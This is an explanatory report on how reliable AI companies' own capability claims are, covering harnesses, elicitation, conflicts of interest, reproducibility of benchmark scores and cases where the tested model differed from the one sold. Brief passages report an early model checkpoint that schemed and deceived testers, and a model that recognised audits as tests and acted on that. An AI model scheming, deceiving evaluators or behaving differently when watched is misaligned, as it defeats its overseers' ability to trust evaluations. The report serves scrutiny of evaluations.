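# Scientific Standards for AI Companies' Claims About Their Own Models

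## What do AI companies publish about their own models, and who relies on it?

Most of what the public knows about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors test each new model before they sell it and publish the results in their own reports. These reports consist largely of capability claims, which are statements that a model can or cannot do a kind of task at a stated level. For example, a company may claim that a model solves research-level mathematics problems, or that it cannot yet carry out a cyberattack without human help. People use these claims to choose products, and the companies use them to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be before release.

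OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 followed the usual pattern. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is an advertisement that includes results. It introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", quotes satisfied customers, and gives forty rows of test scores, most with rival models' scores alongside. Astra trails in a few rows. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The post also contains demonstrations, which are showcased examples of a model at work. Some are clips of Astra operating a computer, which OpenAI describes in a footnote as edited excerpts. Others are new mathematical results, including a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart.

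A system card accompanied the post. This is a long report on a company's tests of a model and on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse, false statements, behaviour under restrictions and dangerous capabilities, with short passages on tests by outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some companies instead publish a technical report, which is closer to a research paper. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it makes a case about how dangerous its current models are. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument in numbered claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the argument could fail.

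These documents can change after publication. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the Astra system card to add, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The launch post had already stated that Astra overstepped its authorised target in 0% of cases in one such test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Fortune reporter compared archived snapshots of the post and found five altered figures. The post's hallucination rate for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later back to 4.2%. The system card has a dated change log, but the changes to the post came to light through the reporter's comparison.

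### One score, taken apart

A single number from the launch post, Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, is enough to explain the terms that anyone reading such claims needs.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished. It scores models against that baseline, so a model that completes every game but wastes actions still loses points.

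The product name "GPT-6 Astra" does not identify the checkpoint that was tested. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a company may test many checkpoints before it sells one. For example, OpenAI explains in its footnotes that "GPT-5.6 Sol", the previous model, means the version in the programming interface and two of the company's products, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT chat is slightly different.

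A language model also needs software to play a game. This software, called the harness, describes the screen to the model, passes on its moves and controls what information it retains. The harness includes prompts, tools, retries and limits on time and text. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long.

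OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any retraining.

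Both of Astra's figures are correct, but ARC Prize treats them as answers to separate questions. The 62.7% measures how Astra compares with other models under the same minimal interface, and the 99.9% measures how well it does with the memory features its maker designed for it. People who use Astra in OpenAI's products have good reason to care about the 99.9%, but the 62.7% is better for comparing models. The launch table is misleading on this point because it puts Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, the score under the official harness that had puzzled OpenAI's researchers, and the footnote on harnesses covers only Astra. Comparing 7.8% with 62.7% is fairer and still shows a very large gain.

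Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. OpenAI states under its tables that it reports the highest score at any effort setting. The 99.9% is the best of six settings, and the top setting scored 98.6%, a difference that matters little. But a tester who used the standard harness and stopped at medium effort would have made the same model look far weaker. Readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the tester failed to elicit its full ability.

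It also matters who runs the test. OpenAI's July experiment was a first-party evaluation, meaning that the developer tested its own model. ARC Prize's September results are a third-party evaluation because someone other than the developer published them, and they come from games that the foundation does not release to the public. The launch post mixes such results with rows like "internal computer use safety benchmark", where OpenAI supplied both the test and the score. Third-party testing is difficult in its own way because outsiders depend on what the company gives them access to. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because they could not readily tell whether an answer came from the new model or from a lesser one under the same name.

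### An interest that pulls more than one way

A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, because other people rely on its judgement and it stands to gain if that judgement comes out a certain way. Having a conflict of interest does not imply wrongdoing. A father who referees his son's match has one even if he calls every foul correctly, but the other team cannot tell from the final score whether he did.

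*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes AI developers' vested interest in favourable audit results. Which results are favourable depends on the claim, but for most claims they are the ones that make the model look capable, because launch posts are meant to sell the model and buyers pay for ability.

Companies have the opposite incentive when a high score would trigger stronger safeguards, because safeguards annoy paying customers. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires these safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own policy. Its launch post warned that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and that Astra would refuse some tasks that defenders want done. A developer that finds its model just below such a threshold avoids these restrictions.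 The easiest way to stay below it is to test with little effort, or to interpret an ambiguous result as falling below the threshold.

In an older case, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students plan a biological weapon through five stages, from idea to release. It reported no statistically significant effect. Five unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 23% chance of producing at least one, so statisticians demand stronger evidence from each test, typically by using a 1% threshold instead of 5%. OpenAI applied a correction of this kind. Chan argued in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that the five stages were parts of one task and that the natural procedure was to add them up. The total did show a significant effect for people with some expertise. Chan's statistical objection is a good one, but it does not establish why OpenAI chose the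 correction, a standard tool that a cautious analyst might choose for purely statistical reasons. The conflict of interest matters because outsiders cannot tell whether caution or self-interest led to the choice. Companies do sometimes report findings that hurt their interests, such as the "Critical" rating for Astra.

When an AI company says its model is dangerous, it is also saying the model is powerful, which helps sell it. Anthropic's launch post of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities could cause serious damage. The next paragraph said that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from restricting a model of this class to a handful of organisations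 to selling a public version in less than three months. Anthropic may well have been right on every point, and the safeguards were real enough to divert some harmless requests. People usually find an admission more credible when it hurts the speaker, but an AI company's warning of danger does not automatically earn that added credibility, because it may help the company with customers while hurting it with regulators.

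### Who relies on the claims

Customers rely most directly on launch numbers. Chan observed that people use them to decide which company is ahead and often which model to use. Large firms can do better by testing a model on their own work, as several of the customers in the Astra post had done, but the rest of the public reads their verdicts in quotations that the seller selected. Investors look at the same numbers because a lead over competitors affects future revenue. Competitors also republish them. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, the same figures that OpenAI had published.

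Journalists have little time to check a company's claims before publishing. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), by Franzen of VentureBeat, is time-stamped 11 a.m. on the day of the Astra launch. Franzen had received OpenAI's launch materials in advance and attended a closed briefing that morning, but no reporter can repeat a benchmark run in a morning. The headline came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Axios used the same words in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. Both outlets rightly attributed the claim to the company. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied one of the launch's most striking numbers, wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

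Regulation is built to rely on what AI companies publish about their models. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and companies' own safety policies, and found that such frameworks increasingly rely on model evaluations but mostly lack guidance on how evaluators should report them. Companies' legal duties to publish have grown since then.

The company's own safety staff also read what it publishes. They use tests that they or their colleagues ran to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and what protections it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the version for general use. If the tests behind such safeguards understate what the model can do, the staff will unknowingly choose safeguards that are too weak.

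### From model cards to system cards

The idea of a standard document to accompany a model dates from 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card. In a page or two, it would state what the model is for, what data its makers trained and tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The proposal suited a field in which researchers expected to share how they built their systems.

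That expectation weakened as companies took over the leading research. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, included pages of exam and benchmark results but withheld the model's architecture, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The same release included a system card, which is called that rather than a model card because it covers safeguards and risks of use as well as the model.

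System cards have since grown very long. The one for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and a regular reviewer of such cards admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts. The added length covers testing, and outsiders still learn almost nothing about how developers make the models. In the Astra card, the section on model data and training takes up about a page, while the section on whether humans can monitor the model's reasoning takes up nearly thirty. *Behold Mythos!*, also in *The Batch*, reported that Anthropic did not disclose Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods.

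Coverage is uneven even on testing. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. They judged only what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests.

| What the report discloses | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
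| How the company chose and paid them | 0.15 |

The bottom row covers the information that would reveal a conflict of interest. Of the 20 reports, only three by developers and none of the seven by outside evaluators included any of it. The sample ends in early 2025, and the cards have grown longer since then, so the averages may have improved.

Recent critics have made a different complaint, that Anthropic reports results without making clear what follows from them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had found signs of Claude Mythos 5.2 treating its situation as a test, and acting on that, in 43% of one set of audit transcripts. The system card offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit. The blogger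 Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had not reached Anthropic's second threshold for biological weapons, but objected that the company had not made clear what higher score would have changed its answer.

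## Do companies' reported scores agree with outsiders' measurements?

The simplest way to check a company's score is to have someone else run the same test on the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ran GPQA Diamond on eight developers' models. The test has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access.

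Epoch chose each developer's best-performing model among those released between 2023 and 2025 that Epoch had tested itself. It took the developers' own figures from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) |
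|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The largest gap is 2.8 points, or between five and six questions. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores are close to its own and that systematic overestimation is probably rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

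### How much of a score is luck

The last column of the table helps readers judge how much the differences between scores mean. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed treating the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions. A model that gets 85% on these 198 questions would do a little better or worse on another 198. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.85 and n = 198, it is about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the model's score on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

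The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because it combines the errors of both. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference has a standard error of about 3.6, and a lead has to reach about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When both models answer the same questions, analysts can compare them question by question, which cancels out some of the luck because hard questions tend to be hard for both. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the lead needed falls to about 5 points. But this method requires results for each question, which developers and outside testers rarely publish. A lead of one or two points on GPQA is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better. The top two entries on Artificial Analysis' list are GPT-6 Astra at two effort settings, with 96.3% and 96.1%, a difference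 of less than half a question.

Longer tests give more precise scores, but the gain is sometimes smaller than it appears. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. For one set of results, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 with the usual formula and 1.34 after accounting for the grouping of questions by passage.

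Companies often leave out confidence intervals. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how three companies had reported versions of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals, while OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. Google left out the human scores that the other two gave. Readers who rank models without confidence intervals will see differences that may not exist. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for this kind of analysis. Its developers re-examined one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

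### Testing Epoch's comparison

Epoch checked whether each reported score lay within 1.96 standard errors of Epoch's own measurement, and all eight did. This check is lenient because most of the standard error in the table comes from which questions happened to be on the exam, and Epoch and the developers used the same exam. A developer could have added about four to six points to its score, depending on the model, and still passed.

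A stricter test would count only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA and averages the results, which brings this variation below one point for its own figures. A developer that ran GPQA only once could easily be off by two or three points through luck alone. So whether the 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick is noise depends on how many times Meta ran GPQA.

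The direction of the gaps is also slightly suspicious. Excluding Mistral, whose figure came from somebody else, six of the seven reported scores are higher than Epoch's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the developers about one time in sixteen. But the average gap is 1.1 points, which is too small to matter to anyone choosing a model. Developers may also get higher scores because they know better than outsiders how to run their own models.

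A more serious problem is that Epoch included only one model per developer. Anthropic's was Opus 4.1, for which the two scores nearly agree. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic had reported 65% on the same exam, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That ten-point gap is hard to explain by chance. Epoch believes that it and Anthropic used different settings, but could not establish which ones mattered, because testers often do not report their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are).

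GPQA is also among the easiest benchmarks to reproduce, because the questions and answers are fixed, the model needs no tools, and a short program can mark the result. Epoch warns that its finding may not hold for other benchmarks. Repeating the comparison on today's models would show little, since the best of them get nearly everything right and two testers' scores could not differ by much.

Epoch's independence is also open to question. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* pointed out that OpenAI had secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. That is a reason for caution about FrontierMath, but it matters less for a comparison that used an exam Epoch did not write, included OpenAI's competitors, and came with a published table of results.

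### What the public record leaves out

Epoch's result is reassuring, but it covers only eight numbers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled 101,955 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task using tools, they also looked for the harness, the plan the agent followed and its limits.

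The researchers sorted the results by model, benchmark and metric into 50,461 records, 96.5% of which lacked at least one of the basic settings. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records for these cases contained 0.0% of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. None of the benchmark records linked to a preregistration, which is a public statement of what a test will measure, made before the test is run.

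These figures describe a database, and a setting missing from it may be present in the original report. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared collection from which Reuel and colleagues took their results. Contributors to that collection may leave out any setting they do not know. In May 2026, 71% of its test runs came from alphaXiv, a website built around research preprints, and an import from such a source can easily include the score in a table but miss the temperature in a footnote. Companies sometimes publish these details. According to LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, the Chinese company Moonshot gave the temperature and a related setting for Kimi K3.1 Pro's GPQA score in a footnote to its launch post.

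The comparison between developers and outsiders may have the same problem. Many outsiders use standard testing software, and the collection has converters that read settings from that software's logs. Developers tend to publish their scores in blog posts and PDFs, so some of the difference between 0.0% and 16.6% could reflect file formats rather than openness.

The headline figure also depends on what counts as disclosure. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the audit, has since revised its definition, as its *How the four signals are computed* explains. The coalition now checks up to eight items, but accepts any of several settings as enough for each. By November 2026 the database had grown to 134,652 records, and the coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reported that 78% had something missing. The true rate of non-disclosure in the original reports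 is probably lower still.

It is unlikely to be low, however. Epoch, searching by hand, also found settings missing when it tried to explain the Claude 3.5 Sonnet gap. Academics often leave out such details too. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 research papers on systems built from language models and found that 75% did not include the controls on randomness that a reader would need to repeat the work.

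### When several organisations report a score

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. That party was usually an outsider, since outsiders supplied most of the records in the database. The share of results that only the developer had reported ranged from 0.8% for safety benchmarks to 15.1% for agentic ones.

In 94 of 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a 100-point test. None of Epoch's eight gaps exceeded that threshold.

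This finding is weaker than it looks. The 181 groups are a tiny, unrepresentative part of the collection, and Reuel and colleagues found disagreement in 7.2% of all pairings with more than one reporter. The five-point threshold also doesn't account for sampling error. On a 198-question exam with a score around 85%, two honest testers each running it once could differ by more than five points up to 16% of the time. On a 30-question test, a difference of two questions exceeds the threshold. Sampling error could explain some of the disagreements, but it probably wouldn't produce disagreement in half of all comparisons.

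Some of the disagreements may come from comparing scores for different models or benchmarks. Sources write the names of both in different ways, so the researchers built software to match them. In a sample they checked by hand, it identified the right benchmark 77.4% of the time. They give the example of Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from very small to quite large, and a gap of 41 points is about what you would expect if the two organisations had tested different sizes.

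The measure also ignores which score was higher, and it includes disagreements between outsiders. It cannot tell us whether companies exaggerate.

### Why honest testers get different numbers

Harness effects as large as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 may be rare, but smaller ones are common. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, switching the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Multiple-choice exams are less sensitive now than they used to be. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older model that scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge exam with one harness and 48.8 with another. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant on 198 questions.

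The marking rules can affect a score as much as the prompt does. Epoch's marking program gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, scored 15% on GPQA, although random guessing would earn 25%.

Limits on output length cause a similar problem. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, which testers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper attempt at GPQA. Some companies that sell access to it set lower limits, so the model can run out of tokens before it answers. The marking program then records an error, which counts the same as a wrong answer in the final percentage.

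Epoch found that the choice of provider, the company that offers a model as a service, had the largest effect on scores. Many providers can offer the same open-weight model because anyone can download it. Epoch gave the GPQA exam to GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, through different providers and kept everything else the same. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart of 15 providers, the model scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud. Both Mancer and AtlasCloud returned empty or incomplete answers, and Mancer also rejected requests that came too quickly. Fireworks had both problems when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but did well when Epoch connected to it directly.

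A careful tester would not publish a score of 40% obtained in this way. For this experiment, Epoch deliberately counted a question as failed if the provider still returned an error after several retries, but it normally resolves such errors before publishing results. Not every tester is careful, though, and Epoch found that the faults were worse for newly released models, which people most want to test quickly. Batzner and colleagues found a similar fault in the records of HELM, a well-known academic testing project. On one benchmark, the official records for a model called Pythia contained blank answers and scores of zero. When the researchers ran the test themselves, the model produced answers and got a few right.

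The choice of provider matters less for the closed models at the centre of this report, since outsiders usually reach them through the developer's own service. Scores can still depend on which programming interface the tester uses. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, and Epoch's standard tests of OpenAI models use the older one. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a simulated customer-service test between its own interface and the common standard.

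Most of these faults lower scores, although The Decoder describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because a badly configured test environment let it read the solutions. Developers are better placed than anyone to avoid cut-off answers, refused requests and clumsy harnesses, all of which lower a model's score. We should therefore expect developers' scores to be somewhat higher than outsiders' even if every developer is scrupulously honest. We should expect the same pattern if developers try many settings and publish the best result. The ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits either explanation, and we can't tell which is right without knowing the settings.

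This is why the missing settings matter even if the published numbers are accurate. Epoch's comparison makes it unlikely that leading developers routinely invent or grossly inflate their scores, at least on a public exam that anyone can rerun. But Epoch found this agreement on a test where the setup makes little difference to current models' scores. On agentic tests the setup matters far more, outside results are scarcer, and the database records almost nothing about how testers ran the model. A company's score on an agentic test is probably an accurate report of some run, but readers often cannot tell what setup produced it or whether the model would do as well for anyone else.

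## Is the model that was tested the model that is sold?

A published score helps customers only if the company sells what it tested. Outsiders usually cannot check this, because one product name can cover several checkpoints, and anyone who reruns a test gets whatever the company is serving that day. In two cases from 2025, a widely quoted score came from a version of the model that the public never received.

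### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the site turns these votes into Elo scores like those of chess players. On an Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

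Meta released Llama 4 as open weights in April 2025. In its announcement, Meta praised the Maverick model's performance-to-cost ratio and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as a reader noted in the comments on Mowshowitz's blog. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

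The announcement was accurate, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version. Users soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well with voters. On 8 April the Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests for public review. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described this model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. When the Arena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

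In a statement that Willison reproduced, the Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena promised to tighten its policies and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd. AI News noted that it was below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

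The two versions differ less than the fall of thirty places suggests. As The Decoder pointed out, the gaps between models on the list were often marginal, so losing a few votes could drop a model many places. There is also no sign that the substitution affected Meta's other results. Meta's reported GPQA Diamond score for Maverick was within three points of Epoch AI's measurement. The customization seems mostly to have changed the model's manner, which matters a great deal on a site where people vote for the answer they like.

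According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it had experimented with many versions, that the tested one was optimized for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Responding to a separate complaint about the released model's uneven quality, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed services that were still setting it up and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Neither response explains why Meta advertised the downloadable model with the score of a version that was not available to download.

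Heise added that the Arena did not specifically forbid companies from testing customized versions, and that Meta had labelled this one correctly. But testing a model on the site is different from ranking it publicly. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the Arena, announced in March that its leaderboard would include only models that other people could use. If that rule still applied a year later, the Arena shares the blame for ranking the experimental version.

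Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, are stricter. A company that wants a pre-release model ranked must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has collected enough votes on the released model. These later votes are the better protection because they don't depend on the company's word.

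The rules dated 30 April 2026 may leave a gap, because they let the company choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A company could probably use one to reproduce some of the experimental Maverick's chattiness without changing the weights. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, does not include that permission. The identity rule also does not limit how many candidates a company tries before choosing one to release. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch.

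### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In December, OpenAI said o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model exceeded 2%. ARC Prize tested the same preview version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Epoch AI and ARC Prize then tested the released model.

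| Version of o3 | Test | Computation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | FrontierMath | "Aggressive", in OpenAI's description | Over 25% |
| Release, April 2025 | FrontierMath | Ordinary public access | About 10% |
| Preview, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Release, April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
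| Release, April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |

OpenAI did not dispute the lower figures. One of its researchers, Wenda Zhou, said the company had optimized the released version for speed and practical use, and that this might change some benchmark results. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that it used less computation at every setting, and that the company had tuned it for use in products.

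At least three things could have lowered the scores: a different checkpoint, less computation per question and, on FrontierMath, a different set of questions. Computation is the easiest to isolate, because ARC Prize ran the preview twice on the same puzzles. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 took about 170 times as much computation and raised the score by 11.8 points.

That leaves a gap of about 23 points between the preview's cheaper run and the released model at medium effort. The difference is too large to be chance on a test of 100 puzzles, but it does not measure the effect of the checkpoint alone. The released model still used less computation, and ARC Prize could not get enough answers from it at high effort to report a score. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, which the test's rules allow, but said it had not trained the released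 model on any of them.

On FrontierMath, the questions may have changed too. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. If the larger set included all the earlier problems, a system that solved a quarter of those 180, or 45, and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%, so the new questions alone probably don't explain Epoch's score of 10%. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation or a better harness. Computation probably mattered a good deal, because OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for the preview, and TechCrunch noted that this score was close to Epoch's 10%.

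OpenAI's December claim was probably true of the system it tested, and the company had said that the top score took an unusual amount of computation. But it used the name "o3" for both that system and the one it sold, so anyone who remembered "o3 solves a quarter of FrontierMath" in April would have expected far too much of the product.

### What identifies a tested system

A capability claim should therefore be about a tested system, meaning everything that produced the answers, rather than about a product name. Six facts identify such a system:

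- the version of the weights, including any compression that makes the model cheaper to run;
- the system prompt;
- the tools the model could use, with the rest of the harness;
- the reasoning effort, including the number of attempts per question and how the tester chose among them;
- the safeguards that were switched on, such as filters that block a request or pass it to another model;
- the date of the test, because a company can change a hosted service without changing its name.

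The two Mavericks had different weights. The two versions of o3 differed in both weights and reasoning effort, while Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses. Safeguards can also change a score. Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell when a lesser model had answered, so a low score could reflect the safeguards or a real weakness in Fable 5.

The exact version of the benchmark also matters. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every mention of "OSWorld", a test of computer use, to "OSWorld-Verified". OSWorld-Verified is a repaired version of OSWorld, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

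### When a company should test something it does not sell

Companies sometimes deliberately test a different system from the one they sell. Safeguards can fail, users can find ways around them, and anyone who steals the weights can remove them. To find out how much damage a model could do in those cases, a company has to test it without safeguards. If the model refused a task during testing, the refusal would count as a failure, and the model would look less capable than it is.

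Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with and without extra safeguards. A cybersecurity score for the Mythos configuration is good evidence of what the model can do, and so of how strong Fable's safeguards need to be. But it overstates what an ordinary Fable customer could get the model to do. Measuring that requires a test with the safeguards on, preferably by people who are trying to defeat them. A company needs to report both scores to show whether the safeguards work and what could happen if they fail.

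Testing an earlier checkpoint can also be legitimate. Thorough tests take weeks, training often continues in the meantime, and a problem found early is easier to fix. In 2025 the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and said it had since largely fixed the problem. The early test was useful and the disclosure was unusually candid, but the evidence that the final version was better came from Anthropic itself.

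Finding a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint is much stronger evidence about the final model than failing to find one. If an early checkpoint can plan a cyberattack, the final model probably can too, since further training usually preserves or improves such skills. But later training may also add an ability that the early checkpoint lacked. A company that relies on an early checkpoint to claim that its product lacks a dangerous ability should at least repeat the most important tests on the version it sells.

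### How an outsider could check

A dated version name is the simplest way to help readers match the model tested to the model sold. OpenAI has sold versions of GPT-4o that Arena lists as gpt-4o-0513 and gpt-4o-0806. If a company keeps each dated version fixed, outsiders can test the same one months later, and a system card can state exactly which version its scores describe. But the name alone doesn't show whether the company has changed the model. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older set of rules, required certain outside services to stay unchanged while they were on the leaderboard, but someone who saw only a service's answers would find it hard to tell whether it had complied.

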